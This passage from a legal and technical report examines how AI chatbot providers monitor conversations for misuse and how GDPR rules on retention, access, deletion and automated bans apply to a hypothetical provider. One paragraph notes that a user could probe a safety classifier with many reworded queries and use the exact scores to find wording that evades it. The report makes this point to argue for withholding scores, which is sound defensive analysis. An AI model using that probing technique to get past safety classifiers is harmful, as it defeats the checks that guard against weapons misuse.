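Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the newer arrangement in which customers can store the logs themselves, can work without any Anthropic reviewers. Anthropic treats customer storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options, so storing the logs may not be enough to keep Anthropic's staff from reading them. The software looks for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for stolen passwords. According to Pogorelec, it packages each warning as a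 "Safety Case" that the customer's security team can load into its usual monitoring tools.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing sends OpenAI a limited warning without the conversation text. Such a system still has to keep some information about earlier requests to connect them with later ones, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report. Gogia considers the design feasible but thinks it will be hard to verify that warnings are correct, and notes that investigating them becomes the customer's job.

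Leaving the investigation to the customer works well if an employee misuses the model or a thief has stolen the company's password, but badly if the customer is the offender. A fake research centre that used a model for propaganda would be unlikely to investigate itself, so the provider also needs to receive at least a limited warning, as in OpenAI's design. Checking customers before granting them this arrangement also helps.

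Neither system is easy to apply to consumer accounts. Agathe has no security team to receive a warning about her, and warning only her would protect nobody if she were planning a crime.

### Sealed hardware

Some processors can hide a consumer's conversation from the provider by encrypting part of a computer's memory, so that even the people who run the computer cannot read it. Before sending a message, the user's app requests a signed statement from the processor identifying the software running in this sealed area. If the software matches the approved version, the app encrypts the message so that only the sealed area can decrypt it. The model generates its reply there, and the reply is sent back encrypted.

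Processing conversations in a sealed area of a processor hides the text from the provider's staff, and from police, litigants and hackers who might otherwise obtain it from the provider. Someone with the user's unlocked phone could still read it. Users also have to trust the processor's maker and whoever checked the software. The protection is strong, but researchers have broken into such sealed areas before.

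Christakis proposed a design of this kind, called Sealed Mode, in the first part of the study, and thinks the WhatsApp mode that Meta launched in May 2026 vindicates the idea. Such a design appeals because confidentiality no longer depends on a promise, which a provider can rewrite or a court can override. Christakis still wants rules and good management alongside the technology.

The main objection, which Christakis also raises, is that a provider that cannot see a conversation cannot step in to prevent harm. Governments have long made a similar complaint about encrypted messaging. But a messaging company only carries messages between people, whereas a chatbot provider also supplies one side of the conversation. It can therefore put safety checks inside the sealed area, next to the model. What those checks can achieve depends on what the provider allows out:

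| What leaves the sealed area | What the provider can do | What it learns about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Have the software refuse a request, end the chat or suggest a crisis line | Nothing from the chat |
| Noisy totals for many users | Also measure how common a harm is | Almost nothing |
| A warning linked to an account | Also restrict or ban the account | That software suspects a certain kind of harm |
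| The text of conversations with very high scores | Also have people review it and, if necessary, call the police | Everything in those conversations |

If no data leaves the sealed hardware, the provider can still prevent a good deal of harm. If Agathe seemed suicidal, the model could respond with care and give her the number of a crisis service without anyone at the company knowing. It could also refuse to help with a weapon. Sealed hardware does not remove the need for storage, however, because the sealed area would have to keep an encrypted record between conversations to detect someone who spreads an attack over several days.

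Account warnings would let the provider ban users, but nobody could check the warnings against the conversations. In the earlier example of 100 million conversations, banning every user still flagged after two automated checks would punish about 1,000 innocent people. The provider could let them appeal by sharing the conversation, much as OpenAI's business customers can share text to dispute an alert. This would help people who had asked about something innocuous, but someone whose conversation was harmless but intimate would have to choose between keeping it private and keeping the account.

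Releasing the text of high-scoring conversations would allow proper human review. In the same example, it would expose about 1,000 harmless conversations out of 100 million, which many users might accept if they knew about it. But a government could then demand that the provider release more conversations. Users would need a way to see when the rules for releasing text had changed, such as a public record of every version of the software. Publishing the classifier would help offenders find wording that gets past it, so independent auditors may have to inspect it on the public's behalf.

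If the provider released only warnings to its employees, without the conversations, it might still close the account in a case like Tumbler Ridge, but employees debating whether to call the police would have only a score to judge by.

A provider could offer different levels of privacy for different capabilities. It could make ordinary conversations about health, relationships or money unreadable to its staff, and offer more dangerous capabilities, such as agents that can break into other computers, only in a separate mode that it monitors more closely. Agathe could then ask about wine and antidepressants without anyone at the company being able to read her question, and she would lose little by not having access to hacking agents in the same chat.

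## Can monitoring logs meet the legal requirements?

Most consumer chatbots have no sealed mode, so their providers store conversations that staff can read. The GDPR requires providers to have a legal ground for doing so, and also to collect no more data than they need, delete it on time, keep it secure and respect users' rights.

Heron, the invented provider, makes a useful test case if it now adopts a more typical system with two separate logs.

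| Log | What Heron keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Every chat | 30 days |
| Misuse | Flagged chats | 2 years |
| Misuse | Scores of flagged chats | 7 years |
| Improvement | Chats of users who left training on, and any chat a user has rated | 5 years, without the account name |

Heron's staff read a chat in the misuse log only after it has been flagged, and the company trains its next classifier on the cases they confirm. Its retention periods resemble those in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Suppose that Heron already has a legal ground for each use and an exception that lets it process health data, although lawyers dispute both.

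### Does Heron need everyone's full text?

Under the GDPR's minimisation rule, a company may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Heron's best argument for keeping every chat is that some attacks are visible only across many requests, and it cannot know in advance which requests will matter. Technical data, such as the number of messages an account sent in a day, are a poor substitute because they don't show whether the messages were about malware.

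The best argument against Heron comes from guidance on web filters, which many employers use to check their staff's traffic for dangerous sites and files. The CNIL, France's data-protection authority, recommends that employers keep the content of a request only if the filter detects something malicious, according to Mondaq. Under the same approach, Heron would scan every chat but store only the flagged ones.

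The analogy is imperfect because a filter can often recognise a malicious file on arrival, whereas a classifier has little to recognise in any single question when someone splits an attack into innocent ones. Keeping thirty days of text is therefore defensible, though Heron could do better by keeping the full text for a week and only a short summary for the rest of the month. Reviews would be somewhat less accurate, since a reviewer could no longer check an old summary against the original.

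### How long may a provider keep security logs?

The GDPR sets no specific retention period for logs. In its *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021 portant adoption d’une recommandation* (2021), the French data protection authority, CNIL, recommends keeping security logs for six months to a year. It considers this long enough in most cases to detect intrusions without building up a store of data that attracts attackers or tempts the company to reuse it.

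The CNIL accepts keeping logs for up to three years in common cases where a company needs them to check on its own staff. It accepts longer periods for special reasons, such as searching for past attacks after learning more about a threat. The company must document its reasons, and it cannot justify the period solely by how long prosecutors have to bring charges.

The CNIL gave these figures for logs that record which authorised users opened, changed or deleted a file, and it advises against copying the file's contents into those logs. Its recommendation is not binding and applies to conversation logs only by analogy, so Heron should not treat the figures as permission to keep chats for a year.

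It applies directly to another of Heron's records, the list of which employees opened which chats. Heron can keep that list longer than the chats. If the main data are kept for less than six months, the CNIL recommends leaving their contents out of the access log and using pseudonymous identifiers instead. Where Swiss law requires such logs, companies must keep them for at least one year and apart from the main system, according to the EDÖB, Switzerland's data-protection commissioner. So the record of an employee reading Agathe's chat should outlast the chat.

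Whether Heron can justify two years for flagged chats depends on what counts as flagged. Suppose that Heron handles 100 million chats a month and uses the two classifiers from the earlier base-rate example. After two years, its store of flagged chats would look like this:

| What Heron keeps for two years | Chats in the store | Share that are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the quick classifier flags | 2.4 million | 99% |
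| Only chats that the careful check also flags | 46,000 | 53% |
| Only chats that a reviewer has confirmed | 22,000 | Close to zero, if reviewers judge well |

Keeping chats for two years is reasonable for confirmed cases, because offenders return and investigators need to compare campaigns. It is very hard to justify for 2.4 million harmless chats. Heron needs to keep some false alarms as training data, since a classifier trained only on confirmed cases would go on flagging recruiters and novelists, but a redacted sample of a few thousand would be enough.

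The closest court ruling on old negative records involves SCHUFA, a German credit agency that kept records of people's discharge from their remaining debts. An industry code allowed it to keep them for three years, but the public insolvency register deleted the same information after six months. Keeping the records longer than the register did was unlawful, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). A discharge is meant to let people return to economic life, but the old entry still counted against them.

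No law sets a comparable period for chatbot flags, so the SCHUFA ruling does not decide Heron's case, but it shows that an industry's usual retention period is not a defence in itself. Keeping scores for seven years is the weakest part of Heron's design. Heron needs monthly totals, or scores without accounts, to check whether a classifier has started flagging more chats, and it needs a record of a ban to keep out a banned user. Neither purpose requires Heron to still have Agathe's middling self-harm score linked to her account in 2033. Heron should unlink the score from her account within a year unless a reviewer has confirmed the flag.

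### Security and the impact assessment

The GDPR requires security that matches the risk, and providers already know how to supply most of it. The CNIL advises storing logs apart from the main system, granting access only where strictly necessary, and timestamping and signing entries as the system creates them. Heron can do all of this, and can add the redaction and encryption that some providers already use. A month of everyone's private chats will remain a target however well Heron guards it. This is the strongest objection and a reason to shorten the retention period, but it does not make compliance impossible.

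A company must also carry out an impact assessment before starting any processing likely to create a high risk for people. Heron scores everyone's messages, handles health data on a large scale and may close accounts as a result, so it almost certainly needs one. If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, Heron must consult the data-protection authority before going ahead.

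A provider could easily meet this duty on paper by asserting that monitoring is necessary. A useful assessment would give the classifiers' error rates, estimate how many harmless chats staff will read, and explain why a shorter retention period would miss real attacks. The CNIL accepts a longer retention period for logs if the assessment shows that this is the only way to deal with a high risk to people, so Heron could use its assessment to argue for keeping logs for two years.

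### May users see the flags and scores held on them?

Users may usually see what monitoring logs record about them. The right of access covers all personal data, which under EU case law includes opinions and assessments about a person. Companies may withhold some data to protect trade secrets or other people's rights. The best test of that exception so far is a Dutch case about Twitter, now X.

In October 2023, Danny Mekić shared a news article about European plans to scan private messages for child abuse material. Twitter's detection system flagged his post, which contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and temporarily removed his account from search results. Twitter did not tell him, so he only found out from other users who could not find him, and he asked the company for his data. Twitter reviewed the restriction five days after imposing it, accepted that it was a mistake and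 lifted it, again without telling him.

Twitter answered his request by pointing to parts of its privacy policy. In July 2024, the Amsterdam district court held that this was far too general (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). It ordered the company to provide his reputation scores and labels, and his entries in Guano, an internal system that lists every action taken on an account. Each day of delay would cost Twitter €4,000. The court did not accept Twitter's data download tool as a substitute, because the tool mainly showed what the user had done, not what the company had done with his data. A chatbot provider whose export contains only chat history would have the same problem.

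The court rejected some of Mekić's requests. It refused his request for entries on a blacklist because he had not shown that he was on one, and his request for data sent to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children because Twitter denied having reported him.

X then handed over the Guano notes with large parts blacked out. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports that Mekić received only about 10% of his data. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes how the appeal judges read the unredacted notes and went through X's objections one by one. In April 2026, they ordered X to show Mekić its labels for content moderation, spam, advertising and account security, because X could not explain how showing them to this user would help anyone get round its systems. X could leave out employees' names. It could also give only the date of each automated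 action, because spammers could use the exact times to work out how quickly the systems react.

The objection about evasion deserves more weight for chatbots. Irion, Leerssen and Metikos argue in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, an expert opinion on Guano, that Guano data reveal the results of moderation and not the logic behind it. That holds for a few old labels, but someone seeking help with a biological weapon could send Heron 50 versions of a question, request each one's exact score, and learn which wording looks safest. Heron could prevent this by withholding exact scores and thresholds while still disclosing the type of harm, a rough level, the day and any action it took. It would have to explain why disclosing each withheld item would be dangerous, since the Dutch judges rejected general claims.

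The ruling binds only the parties, but its reasoning follows EU law. Van Bruggen, the Dutch state secretary for justice, told parliament that the ruling applies the existing right of access without reinterpreting it, and that companies can successfully refuse access only in exceptional circumstances (*Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, 2026). The Court of Justice had already ruled out automatic exceptions for trade secrets. An authority or court must weigh the interests in each case (Mondaq, *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*).

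A short retention period can also defeat the right of access. A company normally has a month to answer a request, but Heron deletes log entries after 30 days, so most of what the user asked about would be gone by the deadline. Heron should save a copy of the relevant records on the day a request arrives.

### When do scores and summaries stop being personal data?

Users have these rights only over personal data, so a provider can avoid most of the duties in this section by making its records anonymous. A record is still personal data if someone could reasonably link it to a person, even if the provider has shortened the text or turned it into a number.

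| Record | Is it personal data? |
|---|---|
| A score stored under an account number | Yes |
| A score under a random code that Heron can match to the account | Yes for Heron; possibly not for an outside auditor who cannot match it |
| A summary of one chat | Usually, because the details may identify someone |
| A score with only a type of harm and a month, after Heron has deleted the chat and the code | Usually not |
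| A description of a topic that hundreds of people raised | Usually not |

The second row follows from *EDPS v SRB*, the 2025 ruling on coded comments. White reports that the member states also want to add pseudonymisation standards to the GDPR, which could give Heron a clearer target.

While Heron still holds the original chats, it can often use an unlabelled score's exact time to match it to one of them, so a score in the fourth row becomes anonymous only once Heron has deleted the 30-day log and any flagged copy.

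### Deletion, evidence and objections

A user can demand deletion when the company no longer needs the data, or after a successful objection. The company may refuse if it needs the data for legal claims or if a law requires it to keep the data. A preservation order can override the company's usual deletion schedule.

Suppose Agathe deletes her chat about the wedding after two days. Heron removes it from her history but keeps the safety copy for the remaining 28 days. Its best argument for keeping the copy is that a fraudster could otherwise use the chatbot for a phishing campaign and delete the evidence the same evening. This argument is strong for flagged chats but weaker for a chat that both classifiers marked as harmless, although that chat could still turn out to be part of a larger pattern. Heron could delete the text of unflagged chats within a few days of the user's request and keep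 a short summary for the rest of the 30 days.

Deletion can also hurt the user. Someone Heron has wrongly banned may need the conversation to prove the ban was a mistake, and the GDPR lets people ask a company to keep data they need for a legal claim. Heron should keep the relevant chats until any appeal is over, even if the normal retention period ends first.

Objections raise a similar conflict. The SCHUFA ruling confirms that a person who objects can also have the data erased, unless the company proves it has overriding grounds. Heron could probably prove this for a confirmed fraudster's chats, but would struggle to do so for the seven-year score of someone flagged by mistake.

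### When may software ban someone?

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a decision about an individual is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice treats such decisions as prohibited in principle. The exceptions are explicit consent, authorisation by law, and necessity for a contract with the person. Legitimate interests are not an exception, so even where they allow Heron to monitor its users, they do not by themselves allow software to ban those users.

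Blocking one answer will rarely have a significant effect, but a ban can, depending on the user. Someone who loses a free account and opens another elsewhere loses little, while a freelancer may lose months of work. In the Mekić case, five days of reduced visibility counted as a significant effect because Mekić used the account professionally and being linked to child abuse could have had serious consequences for him, perhaps even trouble entering the United States.

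The Amsterdam District Court rejected Twitter's argument that, because people had chosen the system's settings, its decision was not fully automated. Human involvement requires a person who reviews the individual restriction, considers all the relevant data and has the power to change the outcome.

A reviewer who only approves what the software proposes does not count as human review. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without any personal contact, according to WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023*. Uber pointed to the staff who had checked the decisions, and the first court accepted this. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed and found the checks little more than "a purely symbolic act", as Fountain Court Chambers reports. The court also ruled that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions, according to Eurofound's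 *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's credit scores were already automated decisions if banks gave them a determining role in deciding on loans. SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated the scores and that the banks made the decisions. If Heron's reviewers confirm 99.9% of the classifier's proposals, a court could likewise treat those proposals as automated decisions. The company should record how often its reviewers disagree with the software and test them with cases in which the software is known to be wrong.

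Properly reviewing every account ban would be expensive but possible for a large company, even at high volumes. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 121,000 hours, or the work of about 120 full-time employees for six months. Reviewers could handle many obvious spam accounts in batches. Privacy is the more serious problem, because meaningful review requires someone to read the chats. Article 22 therefore favours having more people read chats, which conflicts with minimisation.

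Heron can reduce this conflict by letting software suspend an account for a few days while a person decides whether to close it. The Amsterdam District Court faulted Twitter for failing to inform Mekić, not for restricting the account while it investigated. If software alone imposed a permanent ban, Heron would have to argue that the need for speed makes automation necessary for the contract. That argument might work for a network opening thousands of spam accounts an hour, but probably not for one person who has been a customer for three years. Even then, the user would have the right to give their side, contest the ban and have a person reconsider it.

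The provider also needs to tell the user what happened. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused as a customer. The judges held that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, and that giving a formula is not enough. Telling a user "our software classified three requests on 4 May as attempts to write malware" would probably meet this standard, but "we closed your account for violating our policies" would not. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* reports that a court in Ghent found Meta had broken the GDPR by not disclosing the automated decisions behind a hidden restriction.

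The European Commission had planned to change Article 22, but an early draft of the member states' position dropped that plan, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital-rights group EDRi. The current rules still apply.

### Why deleting a chat does not remove it from a model

Training changes a model's internal values a little for each batch of examples. In simplified form, one step is

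new values = old values − step size × correction

where the correction depends on both the example and the old values. If Heron trains on Agathe's chat at step 1,000, step 1,001 starts from slightly different values than it otherwise would have, and so does every later step. Her chat's influence therefore spreads through the rest of the training, and Heron can't subtract it afterwards. The only certain way to remove it is to train again without her chat. Researchers are working on cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to prove that these have removed everything.

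Anthropic acknowledges this limit and promises only to leave deleted chats out of future training.

Regulators disagree about whether the model itself then contains personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that language models do not store personal data, so people's rights apply to a model's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. Later that year, the EDPB took the stricter view that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data, or of obtaining them through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Where a company trained a model unlawfully, the EDPB accepts that an authority may order it to delete the data or, if that is proportionate, the whole model. This doesn't settle what happens when the training was lawful and a user later asks for deletion.

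Heron's classifier is more likely than its chatbot to pass the EDPB's test. The classifier returns only a score, so nobody can make it output Agathe's message, whereas a chatbot can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. A classifier is also much cheaper to replace. If Heron trained a new one from scratch every six months, using only the chats still in its log, a deleted chat would stop affecting the classifier within about half a year. Retraining a large chatbot after every deletion would cost far too much, so Heron should instead wait some weeks before training on new chats and remove any that users delete in the meantime.

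### The improvement log is harder to defend

The improvement log serves a less urgent purpose, and Heron has more alternatives to it, such as chats from volunteers. Heron's best argument for keeping whole conversations is that engineers often can't understand a bad answer without the messages before it. This supports keeping some context for a complaint, but not a separate discussion from an hour earlier in the same chat.

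Five years is also a long time to keep chat logs. Meta's experiment with AI characters suggested that recent conversations are more useful for training than old ones. Anthropic once kept data attached to feedback for 10 years, according to its *Data input controls and audit*, and now keeps it for five, so it can evidently work with less. Old chats help researchers follow trends, and the GDPR permits longer storage for research and statistics with suitable safeguards. Heron could keep the full log for a year and a small, redacted sample after that.

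Removing account names also makes it harder for people to access or delete their data. If a company can show that it can no longer identify someone in its data, it does not have to link the data back to that person to answer an access or deletion request, unless the person supplies enough information to find the record. Agathe could do this by quoting her message, but only if she still had a copy.

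Heron could give each chat a random deletion code and separately store the list that links codes to accounts. When Agathe deleted her chat, software would use the code to also delete the training copy. The chats would then clearly remain personal data, but most of them probably would be even without the codes. Anthropic's promise to leave deleted chats out of future training suggests that a provider can remove deleted chats from its training data.

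Objecting should be simple here, because Heron has no urgent reason to train on the chats of someone who refuses. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* reports that in February 2026 the EDPB and the EU institutions' data-protection supervisor asked for more clarity on the right to object if the law is to name legitimate interests as a ground for AI training. Letting a thumbs-down override a user's opt-out does not respect that right, so Heron should ask for permission after the click.

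### Verdicts

"Can be met" means a provider could comply and still use the log for its main purpose. Each verdict applies to the usual practice in its row, and a provider that makes the changes suggested above would do better.

| Log | Requirement | Usual practice | Verdict | What the verdict rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Minimisation | Full text of all chats for about 30 days | Disputed | Argument, with French guidance by analogy |
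| Misuse | Storage limitation for flagged chats | Up to two years at Anthropic, confirmed or not | Disputed; can be met for confirmed cases | Argument, with French guidance by analogy |
| Misuse | Storage limitation for scores | Up to seven years at Anthropic | Not met for unconfirmed flags linked to an account | Argument, with the SCHUFA ruling by analogy |
| Both | Security | Restricted access and access logs | Can be met | Official guidance |
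| Both | Impact assessment | Internal document, with no duty to publish it | Can be met | The GDPR's text |
| Misuse | Access to flags and scores | Users are seldom told of a flag or review | Can be met | Decided Dutch cases about X |
| Misuse | Deletion | A safety copy outlasts the user's deletion | Disputed for harmless chats; can be met for confirmed misuse | Argument |
| Misuse | Objection | No opt-out from monitoring | Can be met for serious misuse | Argument, with the SCHUFA ruling by analogy |
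| Misuse | Limits on automated bans | Software and reviewers share the work; users can appeal | Can be met with real review; not met if review is symbolic | Decided cases about SCHUFA, Uber and X |
| Improvement | Minimisation | Whole chats, including those attached to a rating | Disputed | Argument |
| Improvement | Storage limitation | Up to five years at Anthropic | Disputed | Argument |
| Improvement | Access and deletion | Some de-identified copies are beyond the user's reach | Disputed | Argument |
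| Improvement | Objection | An opt-out, which a rating overrides at some providers | Can be met; not met where a rating overrides it | Argument, with EDPB guidance |
| Both | Deletion from trained models | Deleted chats still influence existing models | Disputed | Argument; regulators disagree |
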